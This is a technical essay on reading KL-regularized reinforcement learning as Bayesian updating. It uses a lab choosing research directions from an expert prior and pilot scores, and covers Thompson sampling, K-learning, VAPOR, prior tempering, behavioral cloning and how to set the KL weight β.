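Bissiri and colleagues describe the Gibbs posterior as a valid representation of uncertainty about the value that would minimize the expected loss. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) disagree in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* They distinguish a belief posterior, which is a conditional belief under a probability model, from a decision posterior, which is a rule for choosing at random among actions after seeing data. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data.

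A likelihood must spread a total probability of one over the data that could have occurred, whichever hypothesis is true. McAlinn and Takanashi turn this requirement into a test, which sums the exponentiated negative loss over all possible data and checks whether the total is the same for every hypothesis.

The lab can easily fail this test. A reward of 0.405 for each success passes if the lab runs ten pilots of each direction, but fails if it runs twenty of A and five of C. The correct log-likelihood also subtracts 0.18 nats for every pilot run. This term makes no difference when all directions have the same number of pilots, but otherwise leaving it out favors the directions tested most, because they have had more chances to succeed.

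If the optimum is a decision rule, expected utility does not explain why it should be random, since reward alone favors the single best option. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that a random policy requires a preference about the policy itself, such as a penalty for departing from a default. They then ask which penalty is reasonable.

Suppose the lab must choose a research direction and an office lease, where the two choices are unrelated and their scores add. Making the choices together should give the same result as making them separately. Among f-divergences, a broad family of penalties, only the KL divergence guarantees this.

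On this account, the experts' 0.60 for A is the lab's default, not a belief that A is good, and β sets the penalty for departing from that default. Z can also no longer serve as evidence for one reward model over another, because adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*. In the earlier keep-or-discard procedure, the lab kept 24% of draws because it subtracted the top score of 0.8 from each score. Subtracting 1 instead would have kept 11% and produced the same policy.

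McAlinn and Takanashi have the stronger argument about β. Bissiri and colleagues want to learn about a real quantity, and people can have beliefs about it. Their argument shows what form the update takes if beliefs depend on data only through a loss, but it gives no reason for beliefs to ignore everything else in the data, such as how widely the pilot scores varied. If the scale can be chosen freely, so can the posterior's confidence, and no one should bet at three-to-one odds taken from such a posterior.

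### The objection from uncertainty about rewards

A pilot mean is an estimate, but π* uses it as if it were the known value of a direction. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, makes this its main criticism of the usual "RL as inference" framework that Levine set out. The framework leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data can reduce. As a result, the "posterior" probability of an action is generally not closely related to the probability that the action is best.

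Their simplest example has one unknown action. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a 50% chance. All the other actions give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The agent chooses repeatedly, and trying action 2 once reveals which kind it is. If there are more than a few rounds, the best plan is to try it immediately, because the agent loses at most 3 relative to action 1 and the gain from a good result recurs every round.

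The usual framework scores action 2 by its expected reward, which is 0. With ten actions, a uniform prior and a temperature (the counterpart of β) of 1, action 2 has weight 1, action 1 has weight 2.72 and the other eight have a combined weight of 21.7. Action 2 therefore gets a probability of 1/25.4, or about 4%, though it has a 50% chance of being the best action. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces this probability to about five in a million. Adding more actions that are known to be slightly worse than action 1 also reduces it, although they have no bearing on whether action 2 is good.

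A human prior does not automatically fix this. Suppose half the experts choose action 1 and half choose action 2, matching the true probability that each is best. Reweighting by expected reward at a temperature of 1 cuts the probability of action 2 from 50% to 27%, even though no one has observed anything new. The experts had already considered expected reward when they chose, and the update counts it again.

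### Thompson sampling and K-learning

Thompson sampling, from 1933, is the oldest fix. Before each round, the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and takes the action that is best in that world. It therefore takes each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, which is 50% for the unknown one. Once it tries the unknown action, it learns which world is true and always chooses correctly from then on.

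K-learning changes the framework less. It exponentiates the reward in each possible world, then averages. At a temperature of 1, the unknown action's weight becomes the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), which is 3.76, whereas exponentiating the average reward gave 1. The same log-of-an-average rule made gambles look good in the earlier example of the risky project, which was a mistake because one project's luck does not carry over to the next. Optimism about the unknown action has some value, because an action that gives a reward of +2 once gives it every time.

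K-learning also sets the temperature. With ten actions it is about 0.2, so the agent picks the unknown action with 88% probability. After the trial, the temperature drops to zero and the agent takes the best action.

| Method | Probability of trying the unknown action first, with ten actions | Average total regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible plan | 1 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.50 | 2 |
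| K-learning | 0.88 | at most 2.2 |
| Exponentiated expected reward, temperature 1 | 0.04 | grows with the number of actions |

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the truth from the start. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, and the bonus is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried that action. If individual pilot scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the temperature were 0.25, a direction with three pilots would get a bonus of 0.17 and one with 3,000 would get almost none. The formula for π* with a fixed β has no such bonus.

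*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* also proves a bound on the KL divergence between the true probabilities of being best and the K-learning policy, with the true probabilities first. This divergence is infinite if the policy never takes an action that might be best, so K-learning must eventually try every such action. The KL penalty in training puts the policy first, so dropping an action that might be best adds little to the penalty.

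### Uncertainty several steps away

The probability that an action is best can mislead when a decision has several steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave for a reward of zero or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by reaching it. The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way to the last state.

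| Method | Chance of moving right at the first state | Chance at later states | Expected attempts to reach the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponentiated expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | at least proportional to 2^L |
| Probability that the action is best | 0.5 | 0.5 | at least proportional to 2^L |
| Probability that the action is best, given that the earlier ones were | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
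| Thompson sampling | all or nothing, with equal chances | 1 | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that moves right half the time at every state reaches the end of a path with 20 choices about once in a million attempts. Its behavior is inconsistent, because the only reason to move right is a belief that the end is good, and an agent with that belief should keep going. Thompson sampling avoids this mistake by drawing one possible world and sticking to it for the whole attempt.

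A human prior can avoid it too. Suppose half the experts think a long project will pay off and half do not. The doubters leave at the first state, so only believers make choices at later states, and they all continue. A model that imitates these choices moves right half the time at the first state and always after that, which is the two-attempt policy in the table. The expected reward of going on is close to zero, so reweighting hardly changes this policy. If every expert had been a doubter, the model would never reach the end at any KL weight.

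Tarbouriech and colleagues define the correct quantity precisely as the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the optimal policy visits a certain state and takes a certain action there. Computing it exactly is infeasible in most problems, so they approximate it with VAPOR, which solves a single optimization problem in which every local optimum is global. VAPOR adds to each expected reward a bonus of σ√(−2 ln λ), where σ measures uncertainty about the reward and λ is the probability that the policy visits that state and takes that action. The bonus is large when the reward is uncertain and the policy rarely takes that action in that state, and it is zero when the reward is certain.

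The same quantity connects the repairs. Thompson sampling, averaged over its random draws, visits each state and action with exactly the correct probability. K-learning is close to VAPOR but uses one temperature for the whole problem instead of a separate one for each state and action. In DeepSea, a grid version of the chain, VAPOR learned faster than both Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew.

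A simplified version of VAPOR for neural networks, tested on 57 Atari games, matched a standard agent's peak score with about half as much play. An agent with a fixed bonus for randomness needed about 1.5 times as much play as the simplified VAPOR to reach its own peak. The chain example shows the difference in principle more clearly than the Atari result, which compares particular implementations and depends on a looser approximation.

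*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) stays closer to Levine's framework. It keeps the optimality variable and adds a binary variable for whether the agent is uncertain. The reward becomes a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, and the weight shifts toward the estimate as data accumulate. A direction with one lucky pilot would thus get little reward from its score and more from being unexplored. Ma and Lee prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, regret over long runs grows about as slowly as any method can guarantee.

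### The reading that fits research choices

The hypothesis reading fits because the lab wants to know which direction is best, and its pilots are evidence about that. Conditioning on success would instead give the lab information about the experts' proposals, and a Gibbs posterior requires a value of β, which the lab's situation doesn't determine.

The hypothesis reading also answers much of the objection from uncertainty. If, as the lab assumes, one direction is better than the rest, the posterior values 0.22, 0.31, 0.42 and 0.04 are the probabilities that each direction is best. A lab that draws its next pilot from these probabilities is doing Thompson sampling. So the penalized optimum is the same as Thompson sampling when the human prior is a belief about which option is best and the reward divided by β is a log-likelihood. The same holds for the one unknown action. With no data, the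 log-likelihood is equal for all actions, so an evenly split prior stays evenly split.

The objection is therefore sound against exponentiating expected rewards with a β chosen for convenience, but the optimum still has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Reading the penalty as inference is also safe when a program can check each output exactly, as with the answer to a mathematics problem, because the reward is then certain. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* acknowledges that algorithms from the usual framework can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. In research, exploration often is the bottleneck, because a direction that nobody has piloted has no score and its value may not appear until the end of a long project.

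Some of the gap remains even with the right likelihood. Thompson sampling has an average regret of 2 in the one-unknown-action problem, against 1.5 for the best plan, because it does not account for the information a trial would provide. A lab that can fund only one project should choose C rather than draw at random. The hypothesis reading also needs the experts' 0.60 to be a degree of belief that A is the best direction, but imitation training supplies only how often experts choose A.

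## What the human prior's probabilities mean

An expert who thinks A has a 55% chance of being best makes the same choice as one who is certain that A is best, so a record of choices doesn't show the experts' degrees of belief, or credences.

### Frequency and credence

Suppose the lab has only two directions, A and B. Nine of ten experts pick A, and each expert is only 55% sure of their choice. Imitation training gives A a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, or log odds of 2.2 nats. A credence of 0.55 is odds of 11 to 9, or 0.2 nats. If each extra pilot success is worth 0.405 nats, as in the earlier example, B needs six more successes than A to overtake it under the imitation prior, but only one more under the credence.

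More imitation data does not close this gap. A larger record measures the 0.9 more precisely and adds nothing about the 0.55.

Frequency and credence agree if people choose each option with probability equal to their credence that it is best, which psychologists call probability matching. If ten experts were each 55% sure that A was best, 5.5 of them would then choose A on average. Frequency and credence also agree if every expert is certain, because the share of experts choosing A is then the average credence in A. But most people asked to recommend a research direction are uncertain, and they name the one they think most likely to succeed or the one that suits their skills and equipment.

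If the experts are independent, a strong prior can be right even though each expert is unsure. Suppose each has run separate experiments and is right 55% of the time. Each vote then gives 0.2 nats of evidence, so a nine-to-one split for A gives a net eight votes, or 1.6 nats. That makes the probability of A 0.83, which is close to the imitation prior's 0.9 only by coincidence. If 100 independent experts split 90 to 10, the evidence would be 16 nats, making A almost certain, but imitation training would still give A 0.9.

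If all ten experts have read the same few papers, their votes repeat one piece of evidence, and the combined credence stays near 0.55. The nine-to-one split hints at this, because independent experts who are each right 55% of the time would give the better direction exactly nine of ten votes only about 2% of the time. Shared evidence makes people agree, so imitation training can produce a very confident prior from little information.

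### How well experts predict research results

The lab could ask its experts for probabilities instead of choices. Whether that would help depends on how accurate the probabilities are. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 projects, 66 of which had results to compare with the forecasts. The average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field did not help. People who were more confident were less accurate.

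So the lab should use its experts' opinions, but not weight them by each expert's confidence. Track record seems to be a better guide. UCLA Anderson Review describes a separate project on forecasting social trends, in which accuracy was associated with having published on the topic but not with confidence, and teams from several disciplines did better. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters.

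Overestimation matters for the prior only if it affects some options more than others. If the experts overrated all four directions by the same amount, the differences between them would still be correct. If they overrated each in proportion to its value, they would exaggerate the differences, and shrinking them would correct this.

Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment similar to the lab's situation. Doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted the results of a field trial, and the researchers told a random subset of them that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasts were too optimistic, and the news about the pilot did not change them. Self-described experts in the area resisted it most. A lab that updates on pilot scores its experts have already seen would normally count the pilots twice, but if the experts ignored the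 scores, as these forecasters did, the update counts them only once.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares prediction markets, where scientists bet on whether a result will replicate, with a statistical estimate computed from the reported results. Both predicted replication well, but the statistical estimate was slightly more accurate overall and almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that results it gave a 70% chance replicated about 70% of the time. Apparently, the published numbers already contained much of what the scientists knew. Experts who read the same numbers are not independent, so a lab should count their agreement as much less than one piece of evidence per expert.

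All of this concerns predictions about social science, mostly about the size of an effect. Experts may be better or worse at choosing which of four directions to fund.

### Tempering and mixing

A lab that thinks its human prior is overconfident can flatten it by tempering or mixing. Tempering raises every probability to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Mixing takes a weighted average of the prior and a uniform distribution. The last column of the table shows each prior after updating on the mean pilot scores at β = 0.25.

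| Prior | A | B | C | D | Nats C needs to match A | C after the pilots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 0.42 |
| Tempered, exponent 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Mixed with 20% uniform | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.48 |

Tempering with an exponent of 0.5 halves the log-odds between every pair of options. Tempering is the right correction if the experts rank the options correctly but overstate all the log-odds by the same factor. In the two-direction example, lowering A's probability from 0.9 to 0.55 takes an exponent of 0.09, while an exponent of 0.5 would lower it only to 0.75.

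Raising the prior to the power a and updating with KL weight β ranks the options in the same order as updating the original prior with weight a × β. The tempered prior at β = 0.25 therefore favors the same direction as the original prior at β = 0.125, but less confidently, giving C a probability of 0.54 instead of 0.77. A lab that knows how much evidence its pilots provide should temper the prior, because lowering β would overstate that evidence to compensate for a fault in the experts' probabilities.

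Mixing mostly helps the unlikely options, nearly doubling D's probability and barely changing B's. It can be read as assuming a 20% chance that the experts know nothing about this question and an 80% chance that their probabilities are right. Evidence can then change how far the lab trusts the experts, which doesn't happen when tempering with a fixed exponent. At β = 0.25, which is almost the exact weight under the earlier assumptions about pilots, the scores raise the chance that the experts know nothing from 20% to 29%, because C did well and the experts had rated it low.

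Statisticians face the same problem when they want to use data from an old clinical trial in a new one. The old patients may differ from the new ones, so counting them in full would overstate the evidence, but ignoring them would waste data. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power before combining it with an initial prior. The power ranges from 0, which discards the old trial, to 1, which treats its patients as if they were in the new one.

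The lab can treat its experts' votes as the old data. If the ten experts in the two-direction example were independent, their votes would provide 1.6 nats of evidence, and an exponent of 1 would be right. If they had all relied on one shared piece of evidence, an exponent of 1/8 would reduce the net eight votes to the 0.2 nats of a single vote. The exponent thus represents how much of each vote is new information. That is usually hard to know, but the lab can discuss it more easily than an exponent with no interpretation.

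### Options with no probability

If the prior gives an option zero probability, tempering leaves that probability at zero, because zero to any positive power is still zero. Evidence cannot raise it either, because the KL penalty for using the option is infinite. Mixing makes it positive, as it does for every option. In statistics, Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid zero priors for anything that might be true.

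Imitation training can easily break this rule. If experts choose D 5% of the time and the record contains only 20 choices, there is a 36% chance that D never appears. A policy that copies the record's frequencies then gives D a probability of zero, and no pilot result can raise it.

A neural network rarely gives an option a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect. Suppose the prior gives a fifth direction, E, a probability of 0.001, and E would score 1 in pilots. At β = 0.1 the formula for π* raises E's probability to 6%. But training uses only the options that the policy samples. If the run draws 200 proposals from the prior, there is an 82% chance that none of them is E. In that case nobody pilots E, and its score can't affect the policy.

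*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a small controlled setting, the success of training depended on whether the starting model gave the desired behavior enough probability. The paper links this to the classical problem of exploration. Researchers still disagree about how much this limits large models. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes one camp that finds real improvement over the starting model and another that finds only responses the starting model could already produce.

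Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove how bad the problem can be for a policy cloned from too few demonstrations. They construct two control problems in which, at least half the time, no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes close to the demonstrator's performance. Further training on only the clone's own attempts does not help. However many attempts there are, on at least one of the two problems the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at least 0.5 on average, where a single step can earn at most 1.

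Mixing in random actions removes the zero probabilities, but it makes the policy worse in situations where the demonstrations already show clearly what to do. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that in some problems, keeping the policy as good as the clone requires reducing the share of random actions as demonstrations accumulate, which makes the missing actions increasingly hard to find.

They propose to add randomness only where the demonstrations are few. They start from a uniform prior over what the demonstrator might do and compute the average policy under the posterior. With a finite list of actions, the result is simple:

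probability of an action = (times observed + 1) / (total observations + number of actions)

If 20 expert choices were 13 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and none for D, the clone would give D zero probability and this formula would give it 1/24, or about 4%. With 2,000 choices and still none for D, the formula would give it 0.05%. The added probability shrinks as more choices are recorded, whereas mixing in a uniform distribution with 20% weight would keep D at 5% indefinitely.

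Wagenmaker and colleagues then mix this posterior policy with the clone. They prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee. The mixture needs only about A + H times as many samples as the demonstrator to find an action the demonstrator rarely takes, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. No method with the same guarantee can do much better when H is no larger than A.

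For robots, whose actions are continuous, they train many models on random resamples of the demonstrations and use the models' disagreement to estimate uncertainty. They add noise to each demonstrated action in proportion to this disagreement and train the policy on the noisy actions. In tests, they sample several actions from the policy at each step and take the one with the highest learned value estimate.

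| Success rate | Plain cloning | Same noise everywhere | Noise where uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks, before further training | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| The same tasks, after 2,000 practice attempts | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

On a real robot arm with only ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, practice raised the cloned policy from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 5, and the new one from 7 to 13. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the simulated results show the same pattern. In one simulated task, the researchers also varied separately which policy gathered the practice data and which supplied the final candidate actions. The success rate was about 82% whenever the new method supplied the candidates, whichever policy had gathered the data, and 68% when plain cloning did both. So in that task a prior with more spread helped mainly because it offered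 more good actions to choose from.

This method corrects only for uncertainty about what the experts do. If thousands of experts all picked A and each was 55% sure, the formula would still give A almost all the probability. Accounting for doubt about whether the experts are right requires something else, such as tempering or asking the experts for probabilities.

### Priors that are most confident where there is no data

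A cloned policy can also put nearly all its probability on a narrow range of actions in situations that no expert ever faced. With continuous actions, the prior is usually a bell curve for each situation, with a mean (the predicted action) and a variance (how widely actions spread around it). The KL penalty for moving the mean is the squared distance divided by twice the prior's variance. Moving the mean by 0.5 gives a penalty of 12.5 nats if the variance is 0.01 and 125 nats if it is 0.001, so a variance near zero has nearly the same effect as giving actions away from the mean a probability of zero.

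*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that the variance of neural networks trained to imitate was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where one would expect it to be large. This happened because training rewards the network only for fitting the data it has. The penalty was therefore strongest where the prior had the least data to support it.

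The researchers fixed the prior's mean at one that reached 60% of the best performance and varied only its variance. As the variance shrank from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL penalty and the training updates grew enormously, and learning slowed or failed. The mean was equally good in every run, so the prior's increasing confidence alone caused these problems.

A minimum variance does not solve this. The neural-network priors in the experiments already had a floor of about 0.01, and training still suffered. A floor keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward the prior's bad guesses in unfamiliar situations. The prior's variance needs to grow with distance from the data.

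The researchers built one prior from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes more uncertain farther from its observations. They compared it with other priors that had the same mean on a simulated task of opening a door with a robotic hand. Copying the experts by following that mean, with no further training, succeeded about 80% of the time. Training with the Gaussian process's variance raised success to nearly 100%. Training with the overconfident variances from standard neural-network methods reached at most 20% and then got worse.

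The increase in training time was modest for small datasets and larger for big ones. With 15,000 data points from 15 demonstrations, a round of training on one task took 47 seconds instead of 12. On that task, however, a single demonstration of 1,000 points worked as well as all 15.

### Added confidence and added evidence

Raising a distribution to a power above 1 and renormalizing shifts probability toward its most likely outcomes, which researchers call sharpening. Squaring the lab's prior raises A from 0.60 to 0.83. Squaring the nine-of-ten prior turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, even though the experts have no new information.

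*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that KL-regularized training sharpens the starting model's distribution if the reward is that model's own log-probability for an output. Substituting ln π0(x) for r(x) in the formula for π* gives π0(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, rescaled. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, because the update uses π0 as both the prior and the evidence.

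Sharpening can still improve answers. Sampling from the human prior is like asking one expert at random, while a sharpened policy comes closer to following the majority. If the experts' errors are independent, the majority is right more often than a random expert. Sharpening makes answers worse when the favorite is wrong. Squaring the lab's prior lowers the expected pilot score from 0.345 to 0.258, because A, the favorite, scored lowest.

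Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on checked answers mostly sharpens the starting model. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by training three small language models with the same method but different rewards. One reward was for correct answers to mathematics problems, and another was for outputs to which the starting model gave high probability. They also tested sharpening without training, using power sampling, which draws whole answers from the sharpened distribution, and beam search, which looks for the most probable answer. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved. Math-500 is the easier test, while AIME and HMMT are hard competitions.

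| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| Majority vote over 16 of its answers | 66.3 | 49.3 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| Power sampling, exponent 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| Trained to sharpen, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 13.6 |
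| Trained to sharpen, final checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| Trained on correct answers, final checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 16.6 |

On the easier test, added confidence did about as well as added evidence for Qwen2.5-3B, and beam search did better. On the hard competitions, sharpening without training gave little or no improvement, while training on correct answers gave large gains. This is consistent with sharpening working only where the model's most likely answer is usually right. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a more accurate way of sampling from the sharpened distribution. That method beat lowering the model's temperature, which sharpens one word at a time, only when the starting model already suited the task.

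Two details complicate the comparison in the table. Power sampling with an exponent of 1 should reproduce the starting model, but it scored 47.7 on Math-500 against the model's 58.3, so the sampler itself seems to have lowered accuracy. The models trained to sharpen also collapsed partly because of answer length. Every extra word lowers an answer's total log-probability, so the most probable answers are very short. When Mittal and colleagues scored all answers at a fixed length, the final Qwen2.5-3B model solved 60.0% of Math-500 instead of 19.6%. Training on correct answers still did better, at 65.8%.

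The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 tries helps separate the two effects. For Qwen2.5-3B on Math-500, training on correct answers raised single-answer accuracy by 8.6 points but left this share almost unchanged, at 87.9% against 87.5%. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, the share rose from 45.6% to 66.7%, so training made common some correct answers that the starting model had almost never produced. This doesn't show that training can raise an option's probability from zero, because an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance would usually be missing from 16 tries too.

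Mittal and colleagues also varied the KL weight when training Qwen3-4B on correct answers. The model solved 36.9% of AIME 2024 problems with β = 0.01 and 45.3% with β = 0.0001. A small β makes sense here because a checked answer is nearly certain evidence and should outweigh the prior. But if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, β = 0.01 already favors it over a wrong one by 100 nats, enough to overwhelm almost any prior. The optimal policies for the two values of β are then practically identical, so the eight-point difference must come from the training runs.

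## How much an outcome is worth and how fast the prior should yield

A pilot study is much weaker evidence than a checked answer to a math problem, so a lab that learns from pilots needs a larger β than a developer who trains on checked answers. The lab can calculate β if it knows how many pilots it ran, how noisy they were, and how much better a good direction scores than an ordinary one.

### Calculating β from the pilots

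Suppose exactly one of the four directions is good. Its pilot scores have mean μ1, and those of the other three have mean μ0. Scores are normally distributed around these means with variance σ². The lab runs n pilots of each direction, and Δ = μ1 − μ0 is the good direction's advantage.

A score r has a probability density proportional to exp(−(r − μ1)²/2σ²) if the direction is good and exp(−(r − μ0)²/2σ²) if it is ordinary. The logarithm of the ratio between them is the evidence that one pilot gives for its direction being the good one. The r² terms cancel, which leaves

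evidence from one pilot = (Δ/σ²) × (r − m)

where m = (μ0 + μ1)/2 is the score halfway between ordinary and good. A score above m is evidence for the direction, and a score below m is evidence against it. If the pilots are independent, their evidence adds up, so n pilots with a mean score of r̄ give (nΔ/σ²) × (r̄ − m) nats. When every direction has n pilots, the part that contains m is the same for all of them and cancels in the rescaling. The posterior probability that a direction is the good one is therefore proportional to

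π0 × exp(r̄/β), with β = σ²/(nΔ)

This is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with mean pilot scores as the reward and a β that depends only on the pilots. Korbak and colleagues call exp(r/β) the evidence provided by the reward function, which is literally true for this β.

The formula is also nearly exact for the earlier yes-or-no pilots, where the best direction succeeded 50% of the time and the others 40%. At the midpoint, a 45% success rate, a pilot's outcome has a variance of 0.2475, so ten pilots give β = 0.2475/(10 × 0.1) = 0.2475. The exact value was 0.247.

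If σ and Δ are both 0.5, then β = 0.5/n. The table shows the lab's posterior after different numbers of rounds, assuming the four mean scores stay at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. A round is one pilot of each direction.

| Rounds of pilots | β | A | B | C | D | Evidence for C over A (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
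| 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 12 |

After one round the experts' favorite is still ahead, and after five the lab should be fairly sure of C.

### The number of pilots that a fixed β implies

Solving the formula for n gives the number of pilots per direction for which a given β is correct:

n = σ²/(βΔ)

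With σ and Δ at 0.5, β = 0.25 is correct for two pilots of each direction. A lab that always used 0.25 would treat one pilot or a thousand as if it had run two. A thousand pilots would make the mean scores far more accurate, but if the means didn't change, C would stay at 0.42 and A at 0.23, when the lab should be practically certain that A is not the good direction.

Under Bayes' rule, the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate. The experts' preference for A over C stays at 1.79 nats however many pilots the lab runs, while the evidence from the pilots grows in proportion to n. The same happens in Fan's account of how a model learns from examples in its prompt, where the posterior multiplies the prior by a separate likelihood for each example. The KL-regularized optimum instead multiplies the prior by exp(r/β) once, no matter how many observations went into r.

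*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves how much data a learner needs to optimize the penalized objective over many-step decisions. The learner knows the rewards and estimates the effects of its actions from samples. Without a penalty, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. With the penalty and a fixed β, it takes only about twice as many once the error is below β.

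This error is the distance from the penalized optimum, so the extra data only bring the policy closer to a compromise with the prior. To find the best unpenalized policy using the penalty, the learner has to shrink β along with the error it will accept, and the reduction in data disappears. Liu also shows that if β is large enough, the prior is close to optimal for the penalized objective without any data.

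Some researchers reduce the KL penalty as data accumulate. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) modified Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They added a KL penalty for departing from a simple prior policy and gave it a weight of 1/(kt), where t is the number of learning steps and k is a constant they found by trial runs. This weight has the same form as σ²/(nΔ), with t in place of n and k in place of Δ/σ². They chose this schedule because it was simple and worked well, and did not derive it from a likelihood. A schedule based on the size of recent estimation errors gave similar results. Some game-playing search programs also reduce the prior's weight as they run more simulations.

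### How many rounds it takes to offset the experts

A pilot gives on average Δ²/(2σ²) nats of evidence, in favor of the direction it tests if that direction is good and against it if it is ordinary. A round therefore moves the log-odds between the good direction and an ordinary one by Δ²/σ² on average. If C is the good direction, the lab needs 1.79 × σ²/Δ² rounds on average to offset the experts' six-to-one preference for A.

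| Advantage Δ, with σ = 0.5 | Nats per round | Rounds to offset 6-to-1 odds on average | Rounds for a 95% chance that C leads A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 45 | 216 |

The values in the last column are much larger because pilot results are noisy. When Δ is 0.5, C would lead A after two rounds only about 54% of the time, even though the average evidence already exceeds 1.79 nats.

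The advantage is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of rounds, as does doubling the standard deviation of the noise. The table also shows that improving the prior saves more rounds when Δ is small. Tempering the experts' probabilities with an exponent of 0.5, which halves the evidence that C needs, saves less than one round if Δ is 0.5 and about 22 rounds if Δ is 0.1. Calibrating the prior therefore matters more for a lab with weak pilots, which will rely on its experts for a long time. Informative pilots soon correct a badly calibrated prior.

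These calculations require knowing σ and Δ. If the lab believed σ was 0.5 when it was really 1, it would count each nat of evidence as four. An error in Δ scales the evidence by the same factor. After two rounds, C has a probability of 0.42 if Δ is 0.5, but only 0.14 if Δ is 0.1, where the correct β is 1.25. A lab that considers both values of Δ equally likely should average the two likelihoods for each direction, which gives C a probability of 0.26 when μ0 is 0.25.

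The bell-curve assumption matters most for extreme scores, because it makes the evidence grow linearly with the score, without limit. With σ, Δ and m all at 0.5, a single pilot that scored 3 would give its direction 5 nats of evidence, enough to overturn almost any of the experts' preferences. If a score like that might come from a software bug, the lab needs a likelihood that allows for bugs, which limits the evidence one pilot can provide.

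### Directions with few pilots or none

When directions have different numbers of pilots, m no longer cancels, and the lab has to add up the evidence pilot by pilot. A direction with no pilots has a total evidence of zero, which is very different from a reward of zero.

Suppose the lab ran two pilots each of A, B and D but skipped C, which the experts had rated low. With σ, Δ and m all equal to 0.5, A's mean of 0.2 gives −1.2 nats, B's mean of 0.5 gives 0 and D's mean of 0.4 gives −0.4. C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18, even though it had no pilots, because A, the experts' favorite, did badly. If a training program entered C's missing score as zero, it would subtract 2 nats from C and cut its probability to 0.03.

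Filling the gap with the score the lab expects is also wrong. The experts give C a 10% chance of being the good direction, so its expected score is 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30. Entering 0.30 as the mean of two pilots would count as 0.8 nats of evidence against C, even though the lab has only restated its prior. The neutral value is m, the score that good and ordinary directions are equally likely to produce.

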